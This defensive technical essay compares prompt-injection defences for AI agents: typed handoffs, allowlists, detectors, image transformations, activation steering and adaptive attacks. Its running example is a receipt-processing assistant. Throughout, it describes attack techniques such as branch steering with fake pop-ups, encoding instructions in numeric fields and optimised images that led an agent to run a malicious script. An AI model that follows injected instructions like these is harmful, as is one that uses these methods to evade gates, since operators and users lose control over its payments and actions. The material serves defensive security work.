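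Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With its policies switched on, they found no genuine successful attacks, and GPT-4o completed 41 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the environment. An ordinary agent without the policies completed 70 to 99 per cent. They left constrained decoding out of the tested version because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the results are evidence for the labels and variables but provide little evidence about the ranking of types.

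### Three agents that pass on only permitted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a defence based on data types in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may send integers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a set of texts that the developer has vetted. It can combine several of these in one message, which they call a handoff. Text that the privileged model doesn't need to read can still be passed in an opaque variable. The researchers built an ordinary and a defended version of each of three agents.

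The shopping agent looks for a product on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million items. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two integers from 0 to 10, which rate its support for the product and its relevance. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. To attack the agent, Jacob and colleagues added a false warning to one review, claiming that the product was illegal and that the agent must go back and buy something else. They ran 500 shopping requests five times each and counted an outcome only if it occurred in at least three runs.

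The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots. The meeting's description is passed along in an opaque variable. The researchers simulated 100 pairs of people. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar, and a secret phrase in every event description showed whether any of it had leaked.

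The bug-fixing agent repairs software from a written report. Its handoff contains the bug's category, the expected size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place is given as a file number, line numbers and a role from a fixed set. A planner that receives only this handoff writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the original report picks one, but returns only its number. The privileged agent then works on a clean copy of the code. The test used 180 real bugs from a public benchmark, and the attack was an instruction to create an unrelated file.

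| Agent | Model | Tasks completed: ordinary → defended | Attack success: ordinary → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |

The small gains in the first two rows amount to three shopping requests and one meeting, which chance could easily explain. The loss in the third row is real, with the defended agent fixing 81 bugs instead of 123, about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. Unlike a review score or a meeting time, an explanation of why a program misbehaves often doesn't fit a short form.

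Each study used a single fixed attack. That matters less here than it would for a filter, because the zero success rate follows from limiting the handoff to numbers and fixed choices, and the researchers ran the attacks to confirm it. The attack success rates for the ordinary agents could rise or fall with different wording.

The guarantee also covers only what passes through the handoff. The privileged shopping model still reads the rest of the product page as text, so on a marketplace where anyone can sell, a hostile product description would reach it without passing through the quarantined model. Opaque variables can also postpone the problem rather than solve it. The scheduling agent writes the meeting description into the calendar, where another assistant might read it the following week.

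### A receipt in 29 bits

In the receipt assistant, the quarantined model would read the picture the gate has checked and fill in a four-field form. The operator could raise the policy's limit to 1,000.00 to allow for hotel bills and ask for an expense category instead of a merchant.

| Field | Permitted values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | A fixed list | 5 |
| Category | A fixed list | 12 |
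| Total | 0.00 to 1,000.00, in cents | 100,001 |
| Date | The last 90 days | 90 |

The number of different messages is

5 × 12 × 100,001 × 90 = 540,005,400

and log₂ 540,005,400 ≈ 29.0, so one message carries about 29 bits. The small picture it came from could hold 2.7 million. At eight bits per character, 29 bits is enough for three letters, and an instruction to approve a claim needs more than that.

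The total of 0.00 lets the model report that it found no legible amount. Without such a value, the form would force the model to invent a total for an image that doesn't contain one. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, takes the same precaution. Its quarantined model must answer in a fixed schema and is instructed to use an explicit failure value from that schema if it can't complete the task.

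After the quarantined model answers, ordinary code should check every field again before passing it on. For a form this simple, the same code could file the claim, and the operator might not need a privileged model. A privileged model becomes useful if employees type requests that need interpreting, such as "charge this to the Lisbon project".

### Long lists, long numbers and menus

The calculation assumes a fixed number of fields. If the quarantined model can return a list, the capacity grows with its length. A list of L items, each with m possible values, carries up to

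L × log₂ m bits

A price between 0.00 and 1,000.00 holds about 16.6 bits, so a bill with 40 prices could carry 664 bits, or 83 characters. An attacker who chose the prices could encode a sentence in them. The privileged model would have to decode the sentence and then obey it, which is unlikely if nothing prompts it to, but limiting the number of prices has almost no downside. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short for this reason. Having code add up the prices and pass on only the sum is safer still, much as the shopping agent passes on medians.

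A single number needs a limit too, because a sentence of 100 characters can be written as an integer of about 240 digits. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't contain a command, but their definition allows integers of any size. Limiting the integer to between 0 and 100,000 prevents it from encoding such a sentence. For decimals, the operator should also fix the number of decimal places.

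Fixed choices are safe only if their wording is safe. Suppose the operator adds a merchant field whose choices come from the company's register, where restaurants can enter their own names. A restaurant could then register under a name that contains an instruction, and the gate would pass it on as a permitted choice. Staff should approve the names, or the gate should pass on only the entry's number. The bug-fixing agent uses numbers for files, and software replaces each number with the file's path. This is safe as long as the attacker can't add a file and choose its name.

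Error messages are easier to overlook. If the quarantined model returns a sentence where the total should be, the validator might quote that sentence in its error message, exposing the privileged model to it. The validator should return a fixed error code instead. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, warns that such controls are easy to get wrong, particularly where the part of a system that tracks its data meets everything around it.

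### From text to pictures

All three of Jacob and colleagues' agents read text, so applying their results to photographed receipts is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the security guarantee, because the form has the same four fields whether the quarantined model reads an email or a photograph. It is less reasonable for accuracy, because a model may misread a faint total in a photograph that it would have copied correctly from text.

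*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design with images. It applies the dual-model pattern to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The privileged model writes a complete plan, with branches for what might be on the screen, before any model sees a screenshot. A quarantined vision-language model examines each screenshot and returns values such as the coordinates of a button. Another quarantined check returns true or false for a question such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and ordinary software follows the matching branch. The privileged model never receives any of these results, which makes the separation even stricter than a typed handoff.

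Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan, so the design blocks injected instructions. It also makes the agent much less capable. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the defended agent succeeded 28 per cent of the time at the first attempt. With five attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 57 per cent of the tasks, but a user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt. A receipt assistant should lose less capability, because its plan hardly changes from one claim to the next.

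False values still got through. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model returned its coordinates as if it were the real notice. The agent followed its plan and clicked there, which took it to a site the attacker had chosen. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker selects a path that the plan already contains. They also did this with an adversarial perturbation in an advertisement.

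Neither cross-check tested was reliable. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the fake notice in simple advertisements but not in ones where the attacker could rewrite that code. A second model, asked to confirm the answer, could not tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate tasks. The perturbation evaded this check even at a setting that raised many false alarms.

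### False values that fit the form

A restaurant can try to overcharge even if none of its text reaches the assistant. It can print 480.00 where the bill should read 48.00, or print an instruction for the quarantined model to report 480.00. The gate passes the number on in both cases because it lies within the permitted range. The instruction is still a successful prompt injection of the quarantined model, although it can affect only the four fields.

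Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from the attacks they set out to prevent. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) count it as an attack, which they call data injection. Their system replaces even typed answers with identifiers, so the trusted model doesn't see the answers themselves. When an untrusted value is about to enter a privileged operation, the system shows the user the value and its source and asks for approval.

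Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a strict policy would produce frequent alerts. Willison warned in 2023 that people who see too many such alerts learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. An expense system can avoid most alerts by comparing the values with records that the sender of the receipt doesn't control.

If the employee paid with a company card, the best such record is the bank's, which already includes the amount, currency and date. The software can look for a matching transaction and take the amount from the bank's record instead of the picture. The receipt then only identifies an existing payment. If the employee's card has 20 unmatched payments, the attacker can only choose among those 20, which reduces their influence from 29 bits to about 4.3 bits.

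Cash purchases have no such record, so the operator has to combine weaker checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and tax add up to the total | A misread digit or a total altered on its own | A bill with false but consistent prices |
| A second model reads the picture | Some misreadings, and some perturbations computed for one model | A false amount in clear print |
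| Search for earlier claims with the same date and amount | The same bill submitted twice | A second copy with a changed amount |
| The employee confirms the amount | A restaurant's attack on an honest employee | Fraud by the employee |
| A person reviews large claims | Implausible amounts | Small false claims |

The choice of fields matters as much as their size. Costa and colleagues are right that a true-or-false value is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but if the quarantined model returned a field called "approved", an attacker would need to control only that one bit to make the company pay. The fields should contain facts that other software can check, such as an amount and a date, and the decision to pay should follow rules that the sender can't influence.

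### Free text in a structured format

Developers often ask models to answer in JSON, a text format that arranges data in named fields. Software can process JSON easily, but a field can hold a whole paragraph, so an attacker can fit nearly as much text into a field called "summary" as into an ordinary reply.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much protection the format gives by itself. Their agent, built on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, summarised emails and could send new ones. The attacks came from a public competition with 461,640 entries. Removing failures and duplicates left 22,899 attacks, of which 649 succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-5 mini. They used those 649 to test the defences.

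In the two-agent version, a reader processes the emails and can only store a summary, while an actor reads the summary and can send email. The JSON version has fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format, one agent | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, no JSON format | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with JSON format | 0 | 0% |

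Most of the protection clearly came from separating the agents. An agent that reads a hostile email and can also send email can act on the attack immediately, whatever format it uses for its summary. When a second agent does the sending, the attack succeeds only if it still works after the first agent has summarised the email.

In the full version, 63.7 per cent of the reader's summaries still contained material from the injection. A validator looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but Cheng and Tsao had set it to record matches, not block them. The actor read the injected material but didn't act on it. A typed handoff would have kept that material out, so the result wouldn't have depended on how the actor responded.

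The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that JSON adds any protection once the agents are separate. Zero successes in 649 attempts are compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5 per cent. The selection of attacks also makes every defence look more effective than it is, because a model's answers vary from run to run and some of the 649 might have failed on a second try without any defence. Cheng and Tsao tested only one model and no adaptive attacks. The competitors had written their entries to fool a single agent, so they had no reason to make them work after being summarised.

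*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of groups of agents, includes a similar defence called "dual-LLM". Its quarantined model summarises untrusted material, including text in screenshots, and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model is instructed to describe any commands in neutral language instead of repeating them. But an attacker who controls the quarantined model can override those instructions, so Willison's original rule forbids passing such a summary to the privileged model.

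An expense claim may still need some free text, such as the reason for a meal, which the employee can type in the app. If accounts staff want the restaurant's description of the dishes, the gate can store it in an opaque variable, so the privileged model never has to read it. The gate can then show the description to staff as plain text, without links or images.

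## Allowlists compared with filters, denylists and trained resistance

The operator of a public chatbot can't reduce users' pictures to four fields, or say in advance which pictures are legitimate. Most published defences for such systems try to detect attacks, disrupt them, or make the model less susceptible to them. An operator with a good allowlist may also want these defences, for attacks that the list lets through.

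### How the alternatives decide

A pattern denylist refuses an input that matches a known attack. For images, software extracts any words and searches them for phrases that attackers often use. The list can also include hashes of known hostile images. An operator can add an entry within minutes of seeing a new attack, and a narrow entry refuses few legitimate files. But an attacker can get past the entry by rewording the attack. An instruction with ten places where the writer can choose among four equivalent words has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, versions.

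An attack detector is a classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless inputs, and the gate refuses any input whose score reaches a threshold. The detector may give a low score to an attack unlike its training examples, because it learns what attacks look like. An out-of-distribution detector instead learns what permitted inputs look like. Some attack detectors target a single trick. For example, ScaleGuard targets text that appears when a picture is shrunk.

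Input transformations, such as JPEG compression, blurring, rotation and added noise, alter every picture without rejecting any. They are meant to destroy a finely tuned perturbation while leaving the picture usable. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that also transforms every input, but it draws untrusted text as a picture to make the model less likely to follow instructions in the text.

A prompt warning is an operator's instruction that the model should treat any words in an image as data. Nothing enforces the warning, because the model processes it in the same sequence as the image.

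Developers can also train a model to resist injections by rewarding answers that follow the user and ignore instructions in the file. Steering has a similar aim, but it adjusts the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while the model produces an answer, without changing the trained model itself.

### Written instructions and commercial models

*Repeat-After-Me* tested several of these defences on three commercial models. The researchers used 100 questions about document images and gave the model a tool it was supposed to call only if the user's request required it. They added one line of text at the top of each image. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool with exactly the arguments the attacker wanted.

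Without any added defence, instructions in ordinary language succeeded 0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, 9 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 18 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then had another model rewrite the instructions for up to 50 rounds, with 32 versions per round, and the rates rose to 47, 47 and 85 per cent. They tested the resulting images against seven defences.

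| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding extracted text, with suspected attacks removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
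| The same, with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding all extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Halving the resolution was the best choice for GPT-5.5 but among the worst for Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because the models differ in how well they read degraded text. In a separate test with letters 8 pixels high, the attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 76 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

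The last three defences still sent the original image to the model, so a hostile line removed from the text was still in the image. This may explain why the filter did little to protect GPT-5.5.

The researchers wrote these attacks for the undefended models and didn't adapt them to the defences. The 4 per cent for GPT-5.5 is the share of existing attacks that still worked after the change in resolution, but an attacker who knew about the change could use larger letters. The comparison also leaves out how the defences affected ordinary answers.

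### Transformations and perturbations

Image transformations are more effective against perturbations than against legible writing. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to make a model perform a different task from the one the user typed. In one test, the user asked whether the picture contained cutlery, and the attack tried to make the model name an animal instead.

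They computed the perturbations on one open model, MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, and tested them on that model and four others. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the five models for each of three sets of pictures.

| Defence | MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | ImageNet (objects and animals) | TextVQA (pictures containing text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90–100% | 70–100% | 52–100% |
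| Random resizing and padding | 5–25% | 17–39% | 13–35% |
| Random rotation of up to 15 degrees | 10–23% | 22–35% | 15–32% |
| JPEG compression | 6–13% | 17–19% | 7–25% |
| SmoothVLM | 0–1% | 1–4% | 2–10% |
| DPS | 0–53% | 7–72% | 0–55% |

SmoothVLM makes five copies of the picture, blacks out a random fifth of the pixels in each, and takes the most common of the model's five answers. This probably works because a perturbation depends on many pixels acting together. DPS runs the model on three cropped versions of the picture and uses those answers to correct its answer about the whole picture. The results of DPS varied widely between models.

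Yang and colleagues optimised their perturbations over transformed copies of the pictures, so the attack already had some tolerance for such changes. They don't describe a version designed to defeat SmoothVLM's vote. Their defence results don't include accuracy on unaltered pictures, which matters for receipts because blacking out a fifth of the pixels in a small digit could turn an 8 into a 3. Voting over five copies also requires five runs of the model.

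Compression weakened these perturbations much more than it weakened the written instructions in *Repeat-After-Me*, which Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed 65 per cent of the time. Text large enough to read can survive changes that ruin a precise pattern of pixel values.

Perturbations are also harder to use against a model whose internals the attacker can't inspect. Yang and colleagues' best success rates against Qwen2.5-VL were between 13 and 29 per cent. *Repeat-After-Me* tried three perturbation methods on the commercial models. Two never succeeded, and the third succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. Transformations are therefore most useful to operators of open models, because an attacker can download the model and compute a perturbation for it.

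### Steering and training

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared defences for images, video and audio. They injected instructions as a block of text beside the image, a three-second clip of text in the video, or synthetic speech in the recording. They used 1,000 test files for each medium. Each instruction was to print a random string, so the researchers could easily check whether the model had followed it.

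Their own defence relies on a simple classifier called a linear probe. They recorded a model's activations while it followed either the user or the attacker, and trained the probe to distinguish the two. If a is the vector of activations in one layer, the probe computes

w · a + b

where w and b come from training. A positive result indicates that the model is following the attacker. In most layers the probe was almost always right.

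ARGUS uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour. It subtracts a multiple α of w from the activations to bring the probe's result down to a safe value, −τ:

w · (a − αw) + b = −τ

Solving for α gives

α = (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²

If the probe's result is 3, τ is 1 and ‖w‖² is 2, then α is 2, and the new result is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. If α is negative, the activations are already safe and ARGUS does not change them. ARGUS uses a fixed strength for the first token of the answer and this calculation from the second token onwards.

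ARGUS steers the model only if an earlier probe detects an injection, which avoids disturbing ordinary requests. A final probe checks whether the model is still following the attacker's instructions. If it is, the system replaces the answer with a refusal.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of injected instructions the model carried out, and the second is the share of users' questions it answered correctly when there was no attack.

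| Defence | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% / 49.6% | 28.2% / 37.6% | 12.6% / 65.7% |
| General warning about injections | 10.7% / 42.7% | 26.9% / 37.0% | 27.9% / 63.8% |
| Order to ignore instructions in the file | 31.5% / 49.4% | 32.9% / 36.1% | 28.0% / 65.7% |
| Random noise | 7.6% / 46.8% | 9.6% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 41.0% |
| Editing out the instruction | 0.0% / 49.3% | 1.5% / 32.9% | Not tested |
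| Training | 2.3% / 40.7% | 1.6% / 37.2% | 1.4% / 60.9% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% / 49.6% | 0.1% / 37.6% | 0.0% / 65.7% |

Both warnings more than doubled the attack's success rate in audio. Lu and colleagues suspect that a warning can draw the model's attention to the injected instruction. Editing worked very well on images but took about 13 seconds per image and more than nine minutes per video. Training reduced the success rate of attacks on images to 2.3 per cent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by 9 percentage points.

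ARGUS had the best overall results and added only a few milliseconds, but the test was fairly easy. Every injection used the same wording apart from the random string, and the text was black on a white block. The training examples used different wording, so the probes had learned more than a single phrase, but no attacker tried to evade them. The detection probe classified every test file correctly, but with 1,000 harmless files for each medium, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

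*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also alters a model's internal vectors, but only to remove perturbations. After the model answers, the system recalculates how likely that answer would be, once without the image's most unusual features and once with an unrelated question in place of the user's. If the answer depends on the unusual features, or hardly depends on the question, the system treats it as suspicious and has the model answer again with those features removed.

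On four open models, AVERT reduced average attack success from between 86 and 90 per cent to at most 0.6 per cent. The attackers in these tests knew the model but not the defence. On the data used to develop it, AVERT flagged 99.5 per cent of successful attacks and 5.2 per cent of clean answers. At that false-positive rate, 5,000 receipts a month would produce 260 unnecessary flags. Each would lead to a second answer instead of a refusal, so they would be less disruptive than 260 false rejections.

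Both systems need access to the model's internal activations. A company that hosts an open model can install them, but one that uses a commercial service has to rely on whatever the provider has built in.

### Attackers who know the defence

Defences often look much weaker once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for text models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used automated methods that tried an attack and refined it based on the result, and also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent against most of the defences.

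Two defences change the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. In a standard test, attacks against them had success rates as low as 1 per cent, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four detectors and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

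Many of the attacks that got past the detectors resembled ordinary business messages, including one that presented the attacker's request as a routine company policy. A detector strict enough to stop such a message would also stop many legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attack the detector's score after each attempt. An operator can withhold that score, but people in the competition often succeeded with limited feedback. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time.

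These experiments used text, but experiments with images have found similar results. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse websites by looking at screenshots. They placed pop-ups on copies of ten real sites, with ordinary messages such as a request to sign in again. Each pop-up's button led to a page or file the attacker controlled, but the screenshot did not show the address.

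An automated system rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses. The attack achieved its final goal an average of 91.87 per cent of the time across 10 defence configurations for agents that receive only screenshots, and 91.99 per cent across 11 configurations for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The defences included detectors, prompt changes and software that checks each proposed action against the user's task.

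A detector that receives only the screenshot has little evidence of an attack here, because a genuine site might show the same message. A destination allowlist would check the address instead and could block the attacker's page however harmless the pop-up looked. Zhang and colleagues didn't report testing such a list, and attackers can also misuse permitted domains, as the Copilot cases showed.

*Repeat-After-Me* tests prompt warnings against adaptive attacks in a simulated version of OpenClaw connected to a public chat channel. The system's instructions prohibited the model from obeying outside material. Optimised text messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker sent an optimised image with a message, the rates rose to 90 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the images also made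 a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script.

The attacker in that test was an untrusted member of the channel. Accepting messages and images only from people on an allowlist could have stopped the attack without assessing the image. It would also have kept the agent from serving channel members who were not on the list.

Knowing an allowlist's rules helps an attacker choose a form of input that the gate accepts. If the gate correctly refuses every picture with two frames, rewording the message won't get such a picture through, but the attacker can put the same message in a picture with one frame. By contrast, no wording gets text through the typed handoffs that Jacob and colleagues tested.

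### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector's value depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate images. An allowlist wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the legitimate images.

| Result | Detector | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
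| Malicious images stopped | 95 | All that break the policy |
| Malicious images admitted | 5 | All that fit the policy |
| Legitimate images refused | 9,999 | 19,998 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, and only 95 of them are genuine, or about one in 106. In general, if a share r of the images is malicious, the detection rate is D and the false alarm rate is F, the share of genuine alarms is

rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

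For half the alarms to be genuine in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0095 per cent, or one legitimate image in 10,500.

The allowlist refuses twice as many legitimate images here, but its refusals may be easier to correct. If the app reports that a picture is too small, the employee can send a larger one. A detector's score rarely shows the sender what to fix, and a detailed explanation could help an attacker. But an allowlist tends to repeatedly refuse legitimate images from the same people, such as everyone whose phone uses an unlisted format.

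The detector's 95 per cent detection rate is also an average over the attacks in a particular test. If attackers adapt and the rate falls to 30 per cent, the detector will miss 70 of the 100 attacks and still refuse 9,999 legitimate images. If each new version of an attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 50 versions has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one past the detector. An exact rule rejects a file that breaks it no matter how many times the attacker submits it.

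How many attacks an allowlist stops depends on what it permits and what attackers send. If 60 of 100 malicious images have a forbidden format or structure, the allowlist stops those 60 and admits the other 40. It stops none if all 100 are ordinary photographs with printed instructions.

### The approaches side by side

None of these experiments compared an allowlist with a detector on the same images, so the following comparison relies on how each defence works and on results from separate tests with different models and attacks.

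| Approach | Threat it suits | Response to an unseen attack | False rejections | Upkeep | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format allowlist | Malformed files and unneeded formats | Refuses it if it breaks a rule | Legitimate files in unlisted formats | New devices and formats | Exact for file properties, none for content |
| List of known files | Files from strangers | Refuses any unlisted file | Every new or altered file | Approval of each addition | Exact for identity, but approval can be mistaken |
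| Numbers and fixed choices only | Hostile text reaching the model that acts | Keeps the text out, whatever it says | Requests that don't fit the form | Changes to the fields | Exact limit on what passes, but values can be false |
| Pattern denylist | Repeats of known attacks | Admits it | Few, if the entries are narrow | Constant additions | Exact for listed patterns only |
| Attack detector | Attacks similar to its training examples | Depends on the similarity | Set by the threshold | New examples and retraining | Statistical, and weaker if attackers adapt |
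| Input transformation | Perturbations | May spoil it | None directly, but answers may get worse | Tests after each model change | None in general |
| Prompt warning | Simple written instructions | Depends on the model | None directly, but answers may change | Tests after each model change | None |
| Training or steering | Injections that compete with the user's request | May generalise to it | Some unnecessary refusals or worse answers | Retraining or new probes | Statistical, and weaker if attackers adapt |

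### Assistants that have to accept almost anything

Users of a general assistant may want help with anything from a circuit diagram to a photograph of a rash. A detector suits such a service better than a strict allowlist because it refuses only inputs that look suspicious.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. This may help a great deal on a large public service, where many attackers will copy an existing attack instead of designing one. A denylist also helps against copied attacks. Once staff identify a hostile image in circulation, they can block copies of it while developers work on a more general fix.

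The operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing a milder response than refusal. When the detector flags an image, the assistant could still describe it but lose access to email, files and payments for the rest of the conversation. In the example above, 9,999 innocent users would then get an answer without tools instead of no answer. An attacker who got past the detector would still have access to those tools, so the operator would need other limits on their use.

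A detector can also look for misuse that an allowlist can't define. For example, a public chatbot may accept the same photograph of a medicine bottle from someone asking about side effects and from someone planning a poisoning. The service therefore has to consider the user's request and the model's answer as well as the image.

### Combining defences

The defences can be combined because they stop different attacks. In the invented example, suppose the allowlist stops 60 of the 100 malicious images and the detector screens the other 40. If the detector still catches 95 per cent of those, 2 get through. The allowlist also refuses 19,998 legitimate images and the detector refuses about 9,799 more, for a total of 29,797.

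This calculation probably overstates how well the combination works. The detector's 95 per cent applies to all the attacks, but the 40 that pass the allowlist may be harder to recognise than the 60 it removed. An operator can multiply failure rates only if the defences fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 0.1 per cent if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent if they all missed the same ones.

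Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could defeat several detectors at once, so adding another detector of the same kind may help little. A prompt warning, a detector that reads text and a model trained to resist injections all respond to wording, so one carefully worded injection may get past all three. A limit on file structure and a typed handoff work differently, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

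The order also matters. Format rules should come first, before any decoding, and transformations should come before the detector, so that the detector checks the picture the model receives. The typed handoff comes next, and limits on what the system can pay or send come last.

For the receipt assistant, a detector would be a modest addition to these controls. With a 1 per cent false alarm rate, it would send the accounts department about 50 of the 5,000 monthly receipts, which staff could review in an afternoon. They might find a bill containing instructions to an AI system, which the file rules would have let through and the typed handoff would have hidden from staff. The company could then check that restaurant's later bills by hand, even if the instructions had failed.
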